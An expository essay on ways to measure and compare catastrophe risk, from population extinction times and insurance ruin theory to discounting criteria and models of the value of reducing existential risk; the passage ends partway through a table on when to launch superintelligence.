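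Averaging only over the futures in which the catastrophe happens keeps the average wait finite, but it can make a more dangerous action look better. If the only danger is a 10% risk this year, the average wait in those futures is one year. Adding a second danger that might cause the catastrophe a century from now makes the average wait much longer.

A finite average can mislead too. Ludwig (1996), in *The Distribution of Population Survival Times*, modelled animal populations exposed to chance deaths, bad years and catastrophes. Many small populations died out quickly, while those that survived the early period typically lasted a long time, so Ludwig concluded that the expected time to extinction is a misleading indicator.

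Suppose a small group of animals released into a good reserve has a 70% chance of dying out almost at once, and otherwise lasts 1,000 years on average. A larger group in a poorer reserve always survives the start and lasts 300 years on average. The expected time to extinction is about 300 years for both. Yet the chance of extinction within ten years is at least 70% for the first group and 3% for the second.

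If the extinction risk is the same at every moment, extinction times follow an exponential distribution. *On the interpretation and application of mean times to extinction* (1998) explains how to calculate any other measure of viability from the mean alone in that case. For example, a mean of 10,000 years corresponds to a 1% risk over the next 100 years. Readers can still misinterpret such a mean, because 63% of populations with a constant risk die out before reaching it.

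The ecologists Volker Grimm and Christian Wissel responded to the problem of skew by separating the early danger from the later one. Grimm, Lorek and colleagues (2004), in *META-X*, a description of software for conservation planners, give their formula for the probability that a population is extinct by time t:

P₀(t) = 1 − c₁e^(−t/Tₘ).

Here c₁ is the probability that the population becomes established, meaning that its size fluctuates in the way typical for its habitat. Tₘ is the "intrinsic mean time to extinction", the average time an established population lasts. In the example above, the small group has c₁ = 0.3 and Tₘ = 1,000 years, and the large one has c₁ = 1 and Tₘ = 300 years.

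To find Tₘ and c₁, a researcher runs a simulation many times, records the share of runs extinct by each date, and plots −ln(1 − P₀(t)) against t. After a short initial period, the points should lie on a straight line with slope 1/Tₘ and an intercept of −ln(c₁) at time zero. Trouillier and colleagues used this slope for one of their eight measures.

Gusset, Müller and Grimm (2012), in *Establishment probability in newly founded populations*, applied the method to African wild dogs reintroduced to a South African park. They ran 1,000 simulations for each number of eight-dog packs released. With two or three packs, the population might die out before becoming established. With four, establishment was practically assured, and releasing more packs brought no further benefit. Tₘ was about 320 years with two or more packs, because it depends on the park and the dogs' way of life, not on the number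 released.

An average of 320 years implies a 27% risk of extinction per century, so it is less safe than it may sound. The estimate is also fragile, since a one-tenth increase in the chance that an established pack breeds raised Tₘ by about three-quarters. Grimm and colleagues say that such models should be used to compare management options and can't reliably predict the absolute risk.

In the standing example, halving the present century's risk raises c₁ from 1 to about 1.06 and leaves Tₘ unchanged at about 9.5 centuries. (A c₁ above 1, which can't be a probability, means that the start is safer than the later period.) The rival action, which makes all the later centuries slightly safer, raises Tₘ to 10.6 centuries.

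The formula doesn't make extinction any less certain. *On the establishment, persistence, and inevitable extinction of populations* (2016) finds the same pattern in a broad class of populations that tend to grow when below their habitat's capacity and shrink when above it. These populations either fail at the start or stay near that capacity for a time and eventually die out.

### The probability that an insurer is ever ruined

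Actuaries have argued about these measures the longest. The Swedish actuary Filip Lundberg began the mathematical study of insurers' ruin in the early twentieth century, and for decades the field judged a company's safety by the probability that it would ever be ruined.

Gerber and Shiu, in *On the Time Value of Ruin*, set out the standard model. The company's surplus at time t is

U(t) = u + ct − S(t),

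where u is its starting reserve, c is its premium income per unit of time, and S(t) is the total of all claims up to time t. Claims arrive at random at an average rate λ and have an average size p₁. Ruin occurs when the surplus first falls below zero.

The model assumes that premiums exceed expected claims, c > λp₁. The surplus then grows without limit in the long run, and the probability of ruin is below one. If premiums are equal to or less than expected claims, ruin is certain, however large the reserve.

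Let θ be the "loading", the fraction by which premiums exceed expected claims. If the sizes of claims follow an exponential distribution, the probability that the company is ever ruined is

ψ(u) = (1/(1 + θ)) × e^(−θu/((1 + θ)p₁)).

With a loading of 10%, an average claim of 1 and a reserve of 50, the probability of eventual ruin is about 1%. Doubling the reserve reduces it to about 0.01%, while halving the loading instead raises it to nearly 9%. With a 10% loading and no reserve, it is 91%.

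This probability stays below one because the yearly risks in the product formula have a finite sum. The risks fall quickly enough for this because a company that survives tends to grow richer.

When the surplus grows fast, ignoring timing may also do little harm. Amsler gives the example of an insurer with a reserve of 25 million francs, yearly premiums of 110 million and yearly claims averaging 100 million. It has a 0.245% chance of ever being ruined and a 0.241% chance of being ruined within ten years. If it is ruined, this happens after 4.4 years on average.

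### De Finetti's objection

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti knew this theory well. *Bruno de Finetti's encounter with martingales* (Regazzini and Spizzichino, 2011) describes his work in 1938 to give an intuitive meaning to a parameter in Lundberg's upper bound on the probability of ruin. He criticised the whole approach in a 1957 paper. According to *Strategies for Dividend Distribution* (Avanzi, 2009), that paper laid the foundations for the study of when companies should pay dividends.

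He objected that companies don't let their surplus grow forever. As *Optimal periodic dividend strategies for spectrally negative Lévy processes* (2020) explains, they eventually distribute their profits, so Lundberg's theory doesn't give the probability that a real company is ever ruined.

Karl Borch's *The Optimal Management Policy of an Insurance Company* illustrates the objection with a simple insurer. In each period it gains 1 with probability 0.565 or loses 1 with probability 0.435, and it is ruined if its capital falls below zero. If it never pays a dividend and starts with capital S, the probability that it is ever ruined is (0.435/0.565)^(S+1). That is 27% for S = 4 and 0.4% for S = 20.

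Now suppose the company pays out everything above some fixed level Z. Its capital never exceeds Z, so Z + 1 losses in a row are enough to ruin it. If Z is 4, the chance of five losses in a row is about 1.6%, and an unlimited future contains unlimited chances for this to happen, so ruin is certain. It is just as certain if Z is 100 or a million, though it takes much longer.

The company can't use the probability of ruin to choose a level, since it is one for all of them. Minimizing that probability would mean never paying anyone anything, which defeats the purpose of owning the company. Borch thought this was why the theory had never had a significant application. He reports that most actuaries accept that their companies will eventually go bankrupt, and often add that it hardly matters if this is virtually certain to happen within 10,000 years. As he points out, actuaries who say this are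 dismissing the whole theory as useless, and their remark suggests asking when ruin is likely to occur.

De Finetti proposed that a company should instead maximise the expected discounted value of the dividends it pays before ruin. If v is the discount factor and sₜ is the dividend in period t, this is the average of

s₀ + vs₁ + v²s₂ + …,

with no further dividends after ruin. Paying out too early leads to an early ruin and few later dividends. Waiting too long means that the dividends arrive late and count for little.

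The table shows the results for Borch's insurer with a starting capital of 1 and a discount factor of 0.983. Most of the figures are Borch's own, and the rest follow from his formulas.

| Capital above which the company pays out | Probability of eventual ruin | Expected discounted dividends | Average number of periods before ruin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 2.25 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 100% | 3.05 | 14.6 |
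| 4 | 100% | 3.40 | 35.2 |
| 5 | 100% | 3.39 | 50.2 |
| 10 | 100% | 2.47 | 226 |
| Never pays | 59% | 0 | Infinite |

The best whole-number level is 4 when judged by discounted dividends. The expected lifetime can't be used to choose a best level, because raising the level always prolongs the company's life. But it can be used to weigh a longer life against lost dividends. Raising the level from 4 to 5 adds about 15 periods to the average lifetime and costs the shareholders almost nothing.

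*On the optimality of joint periodic and extraordinary dividend strategies* (2020) calls discounted dividends a good criterion of stability because they balance profit against safety. But under this criterion, safety matters only because it allows later dividends. Borch, in *The Rescue of an Insurance Company After Ruin*, gives an example in which each period brings a gain of 1 with probability 12/13 or a loss of 2 with probability 1/13, and the discount factor is 5/6. If bad luck has reduced the capital to 1, shareholders who can't add money do better by taking that 1 out and running the company with no reserve. This is worth 6 to them, compared with 5.87 for rebuilding the reserve to 2, though policyholders might prefer the reserve.

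One remedy is to require a minimum expected lifetime as well. If Borch's first insurer must have an expected life of at least 50 periods, it can keep paying out any capital above 4 and reinsure some of its business whenever its capital falls below 3. It would reinsure about a tenth of its business when its capital is 2, and more when it is 1. Borch thought real insurers behaved much like this.

Hipp (2020) combines the old measure with the new one, maximising dividends while keeping the probability of ruin below some limit. Ruin is certain under any fixed payout level, so a company must let its reserves grow to meet a limit below 100%. The probability of ruin is also useful when something else determines total dividends. In *Some Optimisation Problems in Insurance with a Terminal Distribution Constraint* (2022), an insurer must reach a target for its surplus by a set date, which fixes its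 total dividends, but it can time the payments to minimise its probability of ruin before that date.

Ruin may also not be final. In Borch's first example, an insolvent company has a deficit of 1. Shareholders who pay in 5, 1 to cover the deficit and 4 to restore the reserve, get a company worth 6.82, so the rescue is profitable. In another of his examples, a company with a capital of 1 has about a 15% chance of insolvency in the next period, but only about a 1.6% chance of a deficit too large to be worth covering. A waiting time to the first insolvency does not distinguish between deficits that are worth covering and those that are not.

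### A penalty at the time of ruin

Gerber and Shiu developed a more general measure, which includes both the probability of ruin and a discounted loss. They attach a penalty w to ruin, which may depend on the surplus just before ruin and on the size of the deficit, and discount it at a continuous rate δ:

φ(u) = E[w × e^(−δT), counted only if T is finite].

If w is an insurance payment due at ruin, φ(u) is the fair single premium for that insurance, paid at the start. If w is always 1, φ(u) is the expected discounted loss E[β^T], with β = e^(−δ). If δ is then set to zero, φ(u) becomes the classical probability of ruin.

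For exponential claims with an average size of 1, the measure with w = 1 has the form (1 − R)e^(−Ru), where R depends on the loading and the discount rate. Let one claim arrive per unit of time on average, with a 10% loading as before:

| Starting reserve | Probability of ruin | Average time to ruin, if it occurs | Discounted loss at a rate of 1% per unit of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | 10 | 0.86 |
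| 50 | 0.97% | 465 | 0.0006 |

Discounting hardly affects the company with no reserve, which is usually ruined early if at all. For the company with a reserve of 50, discounting cuts the measured danger by a factor of about 16. A reserve makes ruin less likely and also delays it, but the classical probability reflects only the first benefit.

The penalty can also reflect how bad the outcome is. Two insurers that are equally likely to fail have the same probability of ruin, even if one would fail owing a million francs and the other a billion, which would do more harm. Amsler's measure similarly gives large deficits more than proportional weight.

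### Letting the discount vanish

The link between discounted loss and eventual probability holds for any outcome. If the catastrophe occurs in period T, count one point for the start and one for the end of each period the world gets through before T, with each point discounted. The total is

1 + β + β² + … + β^(T−1) = (1 − β^T)/(1 − β).

Multiplying by 1 − β "normalises" the total, so that a world that lasts forever scores exactly one. Averaging over all possible values of T gives

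(1 − β)[S(0) + βS(1) + β²S(2) + …] = 1 − E[β^T].

The left-hand side is the normalised discounted survival. In the standing example with β = 0.9, it rises from 0.526 to 0.550, and the discounted loss falls by the same amount.

As β approaches one, β^T also approaches one for every finite T, while the loss stays at zero if the catastrophe never occurs. So the discounted loss approaches the probability that T is finite, and the normalised discounted survival approaches the probability of surviving forever. The eventual probability is therefore the limit of a discounted loss, where a catastrophe next year counts the same as one a billion years from now.

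| β per century | Loss without the action | Loss with the action | Reduction | Reduction divided by 1 − β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.4737 | 0.4500 | 0.0237 | 0.237 |
| 0.99 | 0.9083 | 0.9037 | 0.0045 | 0.454 |
| 0.999 | 0.9901 | 0.9896 | 0.0005 | 0.495 |
| Limit | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The action reduces the loss at every discount factor β below one, but the reduction approaches zero as β approaches one. The last column undoes the normalisation by dividing the reduction by 1 − β, and its limit is 0.5, the half-century that the action adds to expected survival. When a catastrophe is certain to happen eventually, the difference in loss between two actions shrinks in proportion to 1 − β, and dividing by 1 − β leaves the difference in their expected waiting times.

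### Breaking the ties

Discounting can rank actions that have the same eventual probability. A policy is Blackwell optimal, after the statistician David Blackwell, if it is the best policy for every discount factor close enough to one. These discount factors are still below one, so differences in timing affect the ranking. Blackwell proved in 1962 that a Blackwell optimal policy always exists if there are finitely many states and actions.

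In the standing example, halving the present risk beats doing nothing at every discount factor, so it is the better of the two by this test. The rival, which lowers every later century's risk from 10% to 9%, beats both for every β above about 0.92, so it is Blackwell optimal if these are the only three options.

The overtaking criterion gives the same verdicts without discounting. Economists introduced it in the 1960s to compare economic growth plans with no end date. It ranks one option above another if, after some date, the first option's running total of value is always higher. Here the value of a century is the probability of surviving it. After N centuries, the total for halving the present risk exceeds the total for doing nothing by 0.5 × (1 − 0.9^N), which is always positive. The rival's total starts lower but exceeds both from the fourteenth century onwards.

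Overtaking leaves some pairs of options unranked. If one option's lead over the other alternates forever between +1 and −1, neither stays ahead. Blackwell optimality can fail when there are infinitely many options, as in de Finetti's problem. For Borch's insurer, the best payout level is about 4 with a discount factor of 0.983, about 24 with 0.999 and about 43 with 0.9999. The best level rises without limit as the factor approaches one, so no single level is best for every discount factor close to one. A company therefore needs a specific discount factor to choose a level.

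A more serious problem is that both criteria use timing only to break ties. Suppose one policy leaves a 60% probability of catastrophe, which would come only after a million years. Another leaves a 59.9999% probability, but the catastrophe would come within ten years. Both criteria prefer the second policy because its tiny advantage lasts forever. Under the overtaking criterion, the second policy's running total takes about 600 billion years to catch up. Few people would accept a roughly 60% chance of catastrophe within ten years for such a small reduction in its overall probability.

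### Giving the distant future a fixed weight

Ordinary discounting has the opposite fault. With a discount factor of 0.99 per year, entirely preventing a catastrophe that would otherwise occur in a million years is worth practically nothing.

In the 1990s, the economist Graciela Chichilnisky proposed a compromise, a ranking in which neither the present nor the future is a "dictator". Roughly, the present is a dictator if changes far enough in the future can never reverse a preference, and the future is a dictator if changes before any given date can never reverse one. Discounted sums make the present a dictator, and a measure that depends only on the long-run limit makes the future a dictator.

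Her criterion adds a discounted sum to a term that depends only on the long-run limit. Applied to survival, with a weight α between zero and one, it is

α × (normalised discounted survival) + (1 − α) × (probability of surviving forever).

With α = ½ and a discount factor of 0.99 per year, the policy that risks catastrophe only after a million years scores about 0.70. The one that risks it within ten years scores about 0.43, if we place the catastrophe in the tenth year. The criterion therefore ranks the first policy higher, as most people would. It would still substantially reward an action that made the later catastrophe impossible.

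In the standing example, the probability of surviving forever is zero with or without the action, so only the discounted part matters. The criterion still requires choosing a discount factor, and it also requires choosing α, which has no obvious right value.

A criterion that combines a discounted part with a long-run part can lead to endless delay. Suppose a society gains a little in every year before it adopts a permanent safety rule, and waiting does no harm as long as it adopts the rule eventually. Waiting one more year always improves the discounted part and leaves the long-run part unchanged, so no adoption date is best. But never adopting the rule loses the long-run part completely.

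### Whether a later catastrophe is less bad

Many philosophers and some economists object to discounting people's welfare merely because it lies in the future, as the mathematician and economist Frank Ramsey did in 1928. At a discount rate of 1% a year, one death today counts for about as much as 150 deaths 500 years from now, and it is hard to see how the date alone could make someone's death matter so much less. The objection doesn't apply in the same way to an insurer's dividends, because shareholders can invest money they receive earlier.

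Some economists reply that treating all generations equally would require too much sacrifice from people alive now. If a small improvement lasts for an unlimited number of generations, its total value exceeds any finite sacrifice, and each generation might have to give up nearly everything for its successors. Kenneth Arrow thought this was reason enough to give the present some priority.

Another reply is that a benefit planned for a later century is worth less today if humanity might not survive to enjoy it. With a 10% chance of extinction per century, the chance that people will exist n centuries from now is 0.9^n, which has the same effect as a discount factor of 0.9 per century. The Stern Review allows for an extinction risk of 0.1% a year, which is almost the same rate. Someone can accept this discount and still hold that a person's welfare matters equally whenever that person lives.

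This reply supports discounting only for dangers that the rest of the calculation leaves out. For example, it suits a calculation about nuclear war that omits the chance of an asteroid impact. In the running example, the survival probabilities already include the 10% risk. Applying a discount factor of 0.9 for the same risk would count it twice and reduce the expected future from nine full centuries to the equivalent of about 4.3.

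The survival discount also has to change with the policy. If an action permanently cuts the risk from 10% to 5% per century, the appropriate discount factor rises from 0.9 to 0.95, and an analyst who keeps it at 0.9 misses much of the benefit. If nobody knows the true risk, the discount rate per century should fall over time, because the estimated risk falls as the world survives.

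## Adding up the value of each period survived

An analyst can also let the survival probabilities do the discounting. If vₙ is the value of period n and S(n) is the probability of surviving to its end, the expected value of the future is

V = v₁S(1) + v₂S(2) + v₃S(3) + …

This sum gives no value to the period in which the catastrophe occurs, or to any later one.

The eventual probability depends only on the level that S(n) approaches as n grows, while the sum depends on S(n) in every period. A catastrophe next year therefore reduces the sum more than one in a thousand centuries, even for someone who values the present and future equally. If every period is equally valuable, the sum is proportional to the average number of full periods survived, which is nine centuries in the standing example. If the danger ends and nearly all the value comes afterwards, the sum is almost proportional to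 the probability of surviving the danger, so it ranks actions in nearly the same order as the eventual probability does.

The action in the running example makes survival to every later date one-eighteenth more likely, so it adds one-eighteenth of V, whatever the later centuries are like. Most disagreements about the value of such an action are disagreements about the size of V.

### Constant risk and constant value

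Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* (2023) starts from a simple model that he credits to Ord. Every century has the same value v and the same risk r, so

V = v(1 − r)/r.

The future is worth four centuries like this one if the risk is 20% per century, and 999 if it is 0.1%. An action that cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, is worth exactly fv. In the running example, that is half a century's value, since V rises from 9v to 9.5v.

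The result does not depend on the level of risk. Halving a 20% risk is worth the same as halving a 2% risk, because the larger reduction protects a proportionally shorter future. In this model, even removing all of this century's risk is worth only as much as one more century. Thorstad directs this argument at people who believe both that existential risk is very high and that reducing it is astronomically valuable.

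An absolute reduction in risk is worth less if the pessimist is right that the risk is high. Lowering the risk by a tenth of a percentage point is worth half a century if the risk is 0.2%, but only a two-hundredth of a century if it is 20%.

A century is still worth a lot by ordinary standards. With ten billion people alive, it contains 10¹² life-years, so removing a millionth of this century's risk would be worth a million life-years. At $100 per life-year, roughly the price at the best global health charities, that would justify spending $100 million. Removing a trillionth of the risk would be worth about one life-year, and Thorstad suggests that lifting several people out of poverty might do more good. He accepts that some work on existential risk may be worth funding for its benefits to people alive today, but he disputes the claim that its value is astronomical.

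### When later centuries are worth more

Later centuries could be worth more than this one if they have more people, or people with longer and better lives. Suppose the value of the nth century is proportional to n, n² or n³. The table shows the value of halving this century's risk, as a multiple of this century's value, if the same risk recurs in every later century.

| Risk per century | Constant value | Linear growth | Quadratic growth | Cubic growth |
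|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 | 5 | 95 | 2,705 |
| 1% | 0.5 | 50 | 9,950 | 3 million |
| 0.1% | 0.5 | 500 | 1 million | 3 billion |

Growth raises the value of reducing risk at every risk level, but much more when the risk is low. With quadratic growth, the same proportional cut in risk is worth about 10,000 times as much when the risk is 0.1% as when it is 10%. A higher estimate of risk, which made no difference in the simple model, now lowers the value of reducing it.

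The cubic column is based on the idea that settlers might leave Earth in all directions at a fixed speed, so the volume of space they occupy grows with the cube of time. Thorstad doubts that anyone would keep expanding like this for so long, especially if the population shrinks as projected. In a dangerous world, the growth would also have to begin soon to matter much, because humanity would be unlikely to survive long enough to benefit from later growth.

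Exponential growth in value can make the sum infinite. At a risk of 10% per century, this happens if value grows by more than about 11% per century, or only 0.1% a year. But Thorstad calculates that if income per person kept growing at 2.1% a year, it would exceed 10¹⁰⁰ dollars within 110 centuries, which is absurd. Income is also a poor measure of value, since a person with a million times the money isn't a million times better off.

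It is more plausible that value rises quickly and then levels off. Suppose that every century after this one is worth a billion times as much as this one. Halving this century's risk is then worth about 450 million present centuries, even if the risk stays at 10% per century forever. So a very large future civilisation can make reducing this century's risk astronomically valuable without any fall in later risk, provided that it arrives early. Thorstad's growth models leave out this case, which is a serious gap if space settlement or digital minds could increase the population that fast.

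### Reductions that last

An action might also lower the risk in later centuries. In the simple model, removing all risk for the next N centuries adds N centuries of value, so a thousand years of perfect safety would be worth ten centuries. Cutting the risk by a fraction f in every century forever is worth

(f/(1 − f)) × (v/r).

In the standing example, halving the risk permanently would add ten centuries, raising V from 9v to 19v, although ΔE would still be zero.

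The value of a permanent cut grows without bound as f approaches one. But at a risk of 20% per century, a permanent 10% cut is worth only five-ninths of a century, and a 90% cut 45 centuries. Neither figure is astronomical, and hardly anyone claims to know how to cut the risk by 90% forever.

### The time of perils

The remaining assumption is that the risk stays the same unless somebody acts. Under the time of perils hypothesis, the risk is high for N more centuries, counting this one, and then drops to a low level r′ for those who survive. An action that cuts only this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth

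fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r(1 − r)^(N−1) × V_safe,

where V_safe = v(1 − r′)/r′ is the value of the future once the danger has passed. The first term is the value gained during the dangerous period, and it is always less than one century. The second can be enormous. *High risk, low reward* gives these values, in centuries, for a 10% relative cut when the risk during the dangerous period is 20% per century:

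| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

(The paper's text gives 160 centuries for a two-century danger and a later risk of 0.1%, but its formula and table give 16.)

The action is very valuable only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day. The first is in danger only for the weekend, so they have a 64% chance of reaching a long and happy life and should spend heavily on staying alive. The second is in danger for a year and has practically no chance of surviving it, so they might as well enjoy the days that remain.

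In the running example, suppose the 10% risk lasts for five centuries and then falls to 0.1%. Halving this century's risk would be worth about 33 centuries instead of half a century. Nearly all of this value comes from raising the probability of reaching the safe period by 3.3 percentage points, because that period is worth 999 centuries.

Higher risk can make the action more valuable here, which weakens Thorstad's general claim that pessimism is a hindrance. The factor r(1 − r)^(N−1) is largest when r = 1/N. If the danger lasts five centuries, removing a tenth of this century's risk does the most for the long-term future when the risk is 20% per century. It does about 4.4 times as much at that level as at 2%. If the danger lasts 50 centuries, it does the most when the risk is 2%.

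### Whether the danger will pass

People who believe in a time of perils usually say that humanity has gained great power from technology before learning to use it wisely. Carl Sagan imagined this happening on many worlds, where some civilisations place limits on their inventions and others destroy themselves. Ord compares humanity to an adolescent that may acquire virtues such as patience and unity.

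Thorstad replies that nobody has explained why these virtues should grow quickly, or how they would reduce the risk enough. A country with 5% of the world's people already has a twentieth of humanity's interest in preventing extinction. Uniting all countries would therefore increase its decision-makers' stake at most twentyfold, while a fall in risk from 20% to 0.01% is a 2,000-fold reduction. This comparison is suggestive, but a twentyfold increase in concern could reduce the risk more than twentyfold. For example, if countries are in an arms race, uniting them might remove most of the danger at once.

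Space settlement is another possible route to safety. Asteroids are very unlikely to strike two planets in quick succession, but Ord puts all natural risk over the next century at one in 10,000, against a total risk of one in six, so removing it would barely change the total. A hostile superintelligence or a group willing to release an engineered pandemic might also be able to reach Mars. Settlements many light years apart would be safer, since a danger would take years to travel between them, but Thorstad does not expect those for millennia.

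The economic argument for a time of perils is more precise. Aschenbrenner, in an early version of the research discussed later in this section, suggested that civilisation might be advanced enough to destroy itself but too poor to want to spend much on safety. As people grow richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose by dying, so they move workers and research into safety. Economists call this pattern, in which a harm rises with income and then falls, a Kuznets curve.

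In the model, existential risk is proportional to C^ε × H^(−β), where C is the output of consumer goods and H is the output of safety measures. If doubling C doubles the risk and doubling H cuts it to a quarter, doubling both halves the risk. If safety measures are effective enough, the risk falls exponentially under the best policy, which leaves a reasonable chance of surviving for billions of years. If they aren't, Aschenbrenner says an eventual catastrophe may be impossible to avert.

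Thorstad considers this among the best arguments for the hypothesis, but he makes several objections:

- **Consumption isn't the main danger.** It drives climate change, but most pessimists worry more about AI and engineered pandemics, which depend on technology.
- **Safety research can be dangerous.** A device that deflects asteroids away from Earth could also deflect them towards it.
- **Governments may not follow the best policy.** Each country bears the cost of its own precautions while most of the benefit goes to others.

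A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 forum discussion of Aschenbrenner's draft, added that fear of being conquered can push countries to build dangerous weapons no matter how rich they are. This is a strong objection because, in the model, danger is a side effect of consumption, and people would reduce that danger if they could afford to.

None of these objections shows that the risk will stay high. *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad 2022) called the hypothesis "probably false", but the later paper says only that the arguments for it are inconclusive. Humans have existed for about 3,000 centuries, which would have been practically impossible at a risk of 20% per century, so the surprising claim is that the risk has recently become so high. Someone who accepts that claim has no obvious reason to think a permanent rise is much more likely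 than a temporary one, except that technology is still advancing.

Thorstad also leaves out the argument that advanced AI might end the dangerous period by managing the other risks. The omission is understandable in a short paper, but many of the pessimists he is answering expect AI to be both the largest danger and the means of ending that period. With the figures above, even a 10% chance that the hypothesis is true would make the standing action worth at least 3.3 centuries, more than six times its value in the simple model.

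### Shorter periods and more kinds of future

A century is too long a unit for judging a law that might last five years. *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* (Muñoz Morán, 2023), a report for the research group Rethink Priorities, therefore extends the model to single years and lets both risk and value vary in any way over time.

In the report's worked example, the extinction risk is 0.2229% a year for the first century, or 20% in total, and 0.01% a year after that, until the universe ends after 10,000 years. The expected future is about 5,117 years long. Halving the risk for the first five years makes survival to any later date 0.56% more likely, so it is worth 28.6 years of a world like today's.

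A more realistic project might remove a ten-thousandth of the risk for five years. Muñoz Morán gives its value for several kinds of future, in years of the present world:

| Course of the risk | Constant value | Linear growth | Quadratic growth | Cubic growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.0005 | 0.0027 | 0.025 | 0.34 |
| Falling exponentially towards a floor | 0.0005 | 0.0031 | 0.033 | 0.56 |
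| Two dangerous periods | 0.0073 | 0.74 | 147 | 44,100 |
| One dangerous period | 0.0089 | 0.91 | 182 | 54,600 |

The smallest of these values is about four million life-years. The largest is about 100 million times as great, and it requires both a time of perils and cubic growth. With one dangerous period, switching from constant value to cubic growth multiplies the result by about six million. (The report's text gives 11 million, which doesn't match its table.) Adding a second dangerous period lowers the value by only about a fifth.

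How long the reduction in risk lasts also matters. With constant risk and constant value, an action that works for 50 years is worth 47 times as much as one that works for one year. Extending the effect from 50 years to 2,000 multiplies the value by only nine, because the world may well have ended by then. Muñoz Morán doubts that many actions could reduce the risk for more than 50 years. A law's effect would last only five years if another government would have passed the same law five years later.

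The main weakness is the assumption that the risk never falls below some level above zero. In the time-of-perils rows, even the later risk of 0.01% a year leaves only about a one in 10⁴³ chance of surviving a million years. The report proves that V is finite if the risk approaches a level above zero and value doesn't grow exponentially without limit. Otherwise V can be infinite, like the expected waiting time, and ranking actions then requires an end date or the overtaking criterion.

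### Effects that a later event can erase

Tarsney's model also uses cubic growth but treats the rate at which effects disappear as uncertain. An action that saves civilisation makes a difference only until some later event makes the outcome the same either way. A second catastrophe might destroy the saved civilisation, or another intelligent species might evolve and replace the one that would have died. If such events happen at a steady rate, the chance that the action still matters shrinks by the same proportion each century.

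Suppose an action raises the probability of survival by one in a million. If value is constant and there is a 1% chance per century of an event that erases the effect, the action is worth about a ten-thousandth of a present century. If value instead grows cubically from now on, the action is worth almost 600 present centuries. But if the chance of erasure is 10% per century, the action is worth only about a twentieth of a present century, even with cubic growth.

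With cubic growth, V depends roughly on the inverse fourth power of the erasure rate, so a hundredfold lower rate makes the action 100 million times as valuable. Someone who is 99% sure the rate is 1% per century, and assigns the remaining 1% probability to a rate of 0.01%, gets nearly all of the expected value from the second possibility. This is why Tarsney warns about tiny probabilities. The growth must also continue for a very long time in those futures, but settlers can reach only a finite part of the universe.

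### Bringing everything forward

In these models, actions change the probability of survival but not the pace of history. Ord has studied the opposite case, in which technological and social progress happens sooner. He argues that the value of speeding up progress depends on whether it also brings forward the end of humanity.

Suppose the value of a year rises steadily from 1 today to 10 a thousand years from now, when humanity dies out. The total is about 5,500. If everything happens one year earlier but the end date doesn't move, people skip a year worth 1 and add one at the end worth 10, for a net gain of 9, or less than 0.2% of the total. If the end also comes a year earlier, they skip the first year without adding one at the end, and the total falls by 1. Raising the probability of having this future by one percentage point would be worth 55.

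Faster progress wouldn't hasten an end caused by the death of the Sun, but it probably would hasten one caused by a new weapon. Ord thinks the usual case for speeding up all progress is weak because so little is known about which kind of end to expect. He prefers to advance protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones. Even so, nine years of present value for every year of acceleration would be a huge return by the standards of ordinary policy, and is small only compared with the whole future.

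Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that faster technological development may raise the risk of catastrophe in the short run but lower the probability that one ever occurs. One reason is the Kuznets curve, since faster growth makes people rich enough to pay for safety sooner. The other is that a society that develops faster spends less time at each dangerous stage.

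2PM's *On "Existential Risk and Growth"* (2026) quotes a passage from the 2025 version that distinguishes "state risk", which continues for as long as a dangerous technology exists, from "transition risk", the one-off risk of the experiments that lead to new technologies. Doing the experiments sooner leaves the total transition risk unchanged if each is equally dangerous whenever it happens, but raises the total if doing them faster makes each one more dangerous.

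For example, suppose a society will reach safety in 100 years at its present pace. State risk is 0.1% a year, and the experiments add 2.5 percentage points in total. Suppose the yearly risk from experiments grows with the square of the pace.

| Pace | Years until safety | Total state risk | Total transition risk | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 200 | 20% | 1.25% | 21.25% |
| Present | 100 | 10% | 2.5% | 12.5% |
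| Double | 50 | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Four times | 25 | 2.5% | 10% | 12.5% |

(The sums slightly overstate the probability of catastrophe.)

Doubling the pace raises the risk over the next 50 years from about 6% to 10%, but lowers the total risk from 12.5% to 10%. The slower pace is therefore better when judged by a 50-year deadline but worse when judged by the eventual probability. Stopping completely avoids the experiments but leaves the state risk in place forever. In the newest version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the pace with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high".

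That conclusion depends on a safer stage lying ahead. If each new technology adds as much lasting danger as it removes, faster progress won't bring a safe period any sooner. The 2024 version also makes an exception for sufficiently extreme policy failures, which fear of rivals could cause. The argument is a good reason not to assume that slower progress is always safer, but the best pace depends on quantities that nobody has measured.

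### Life-years for people alive today

The sum can also count only people who already exist, for whom speed matters as well as safety. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) does this for superintelligent AI, which might cure ageing or kill everyone.

He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average. If a successful superintelligence reduced everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching it immediately, compared with never launching it, therefore increases the expected number of life-years if the probability x of killing everyone satisfies

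(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means that x is below about 97%. If the technology raised life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the limit would be 33%.

It is more useful to compare launching now with launching later, after more safety research. If people alive today die at a constant rate, about 2.5% of them die during each year of delay. Suppose an immediate launch has a 50% chance of killing everyone, and research lowers that risk by a tenth each year. Suppose also that, until the launch, humanity has a 10% chance per century of going extinct from other dangers. The table leaves those dangers out of the life-year calculations because they make little difference there.

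| Delay | Risk at launch | Expected life-years per person now alive | Chance that humanity survives past the launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 700 | 50% |
| 9 years | 19% | 909 | 80% |
| 37 years | 1% | 574 | 95% |

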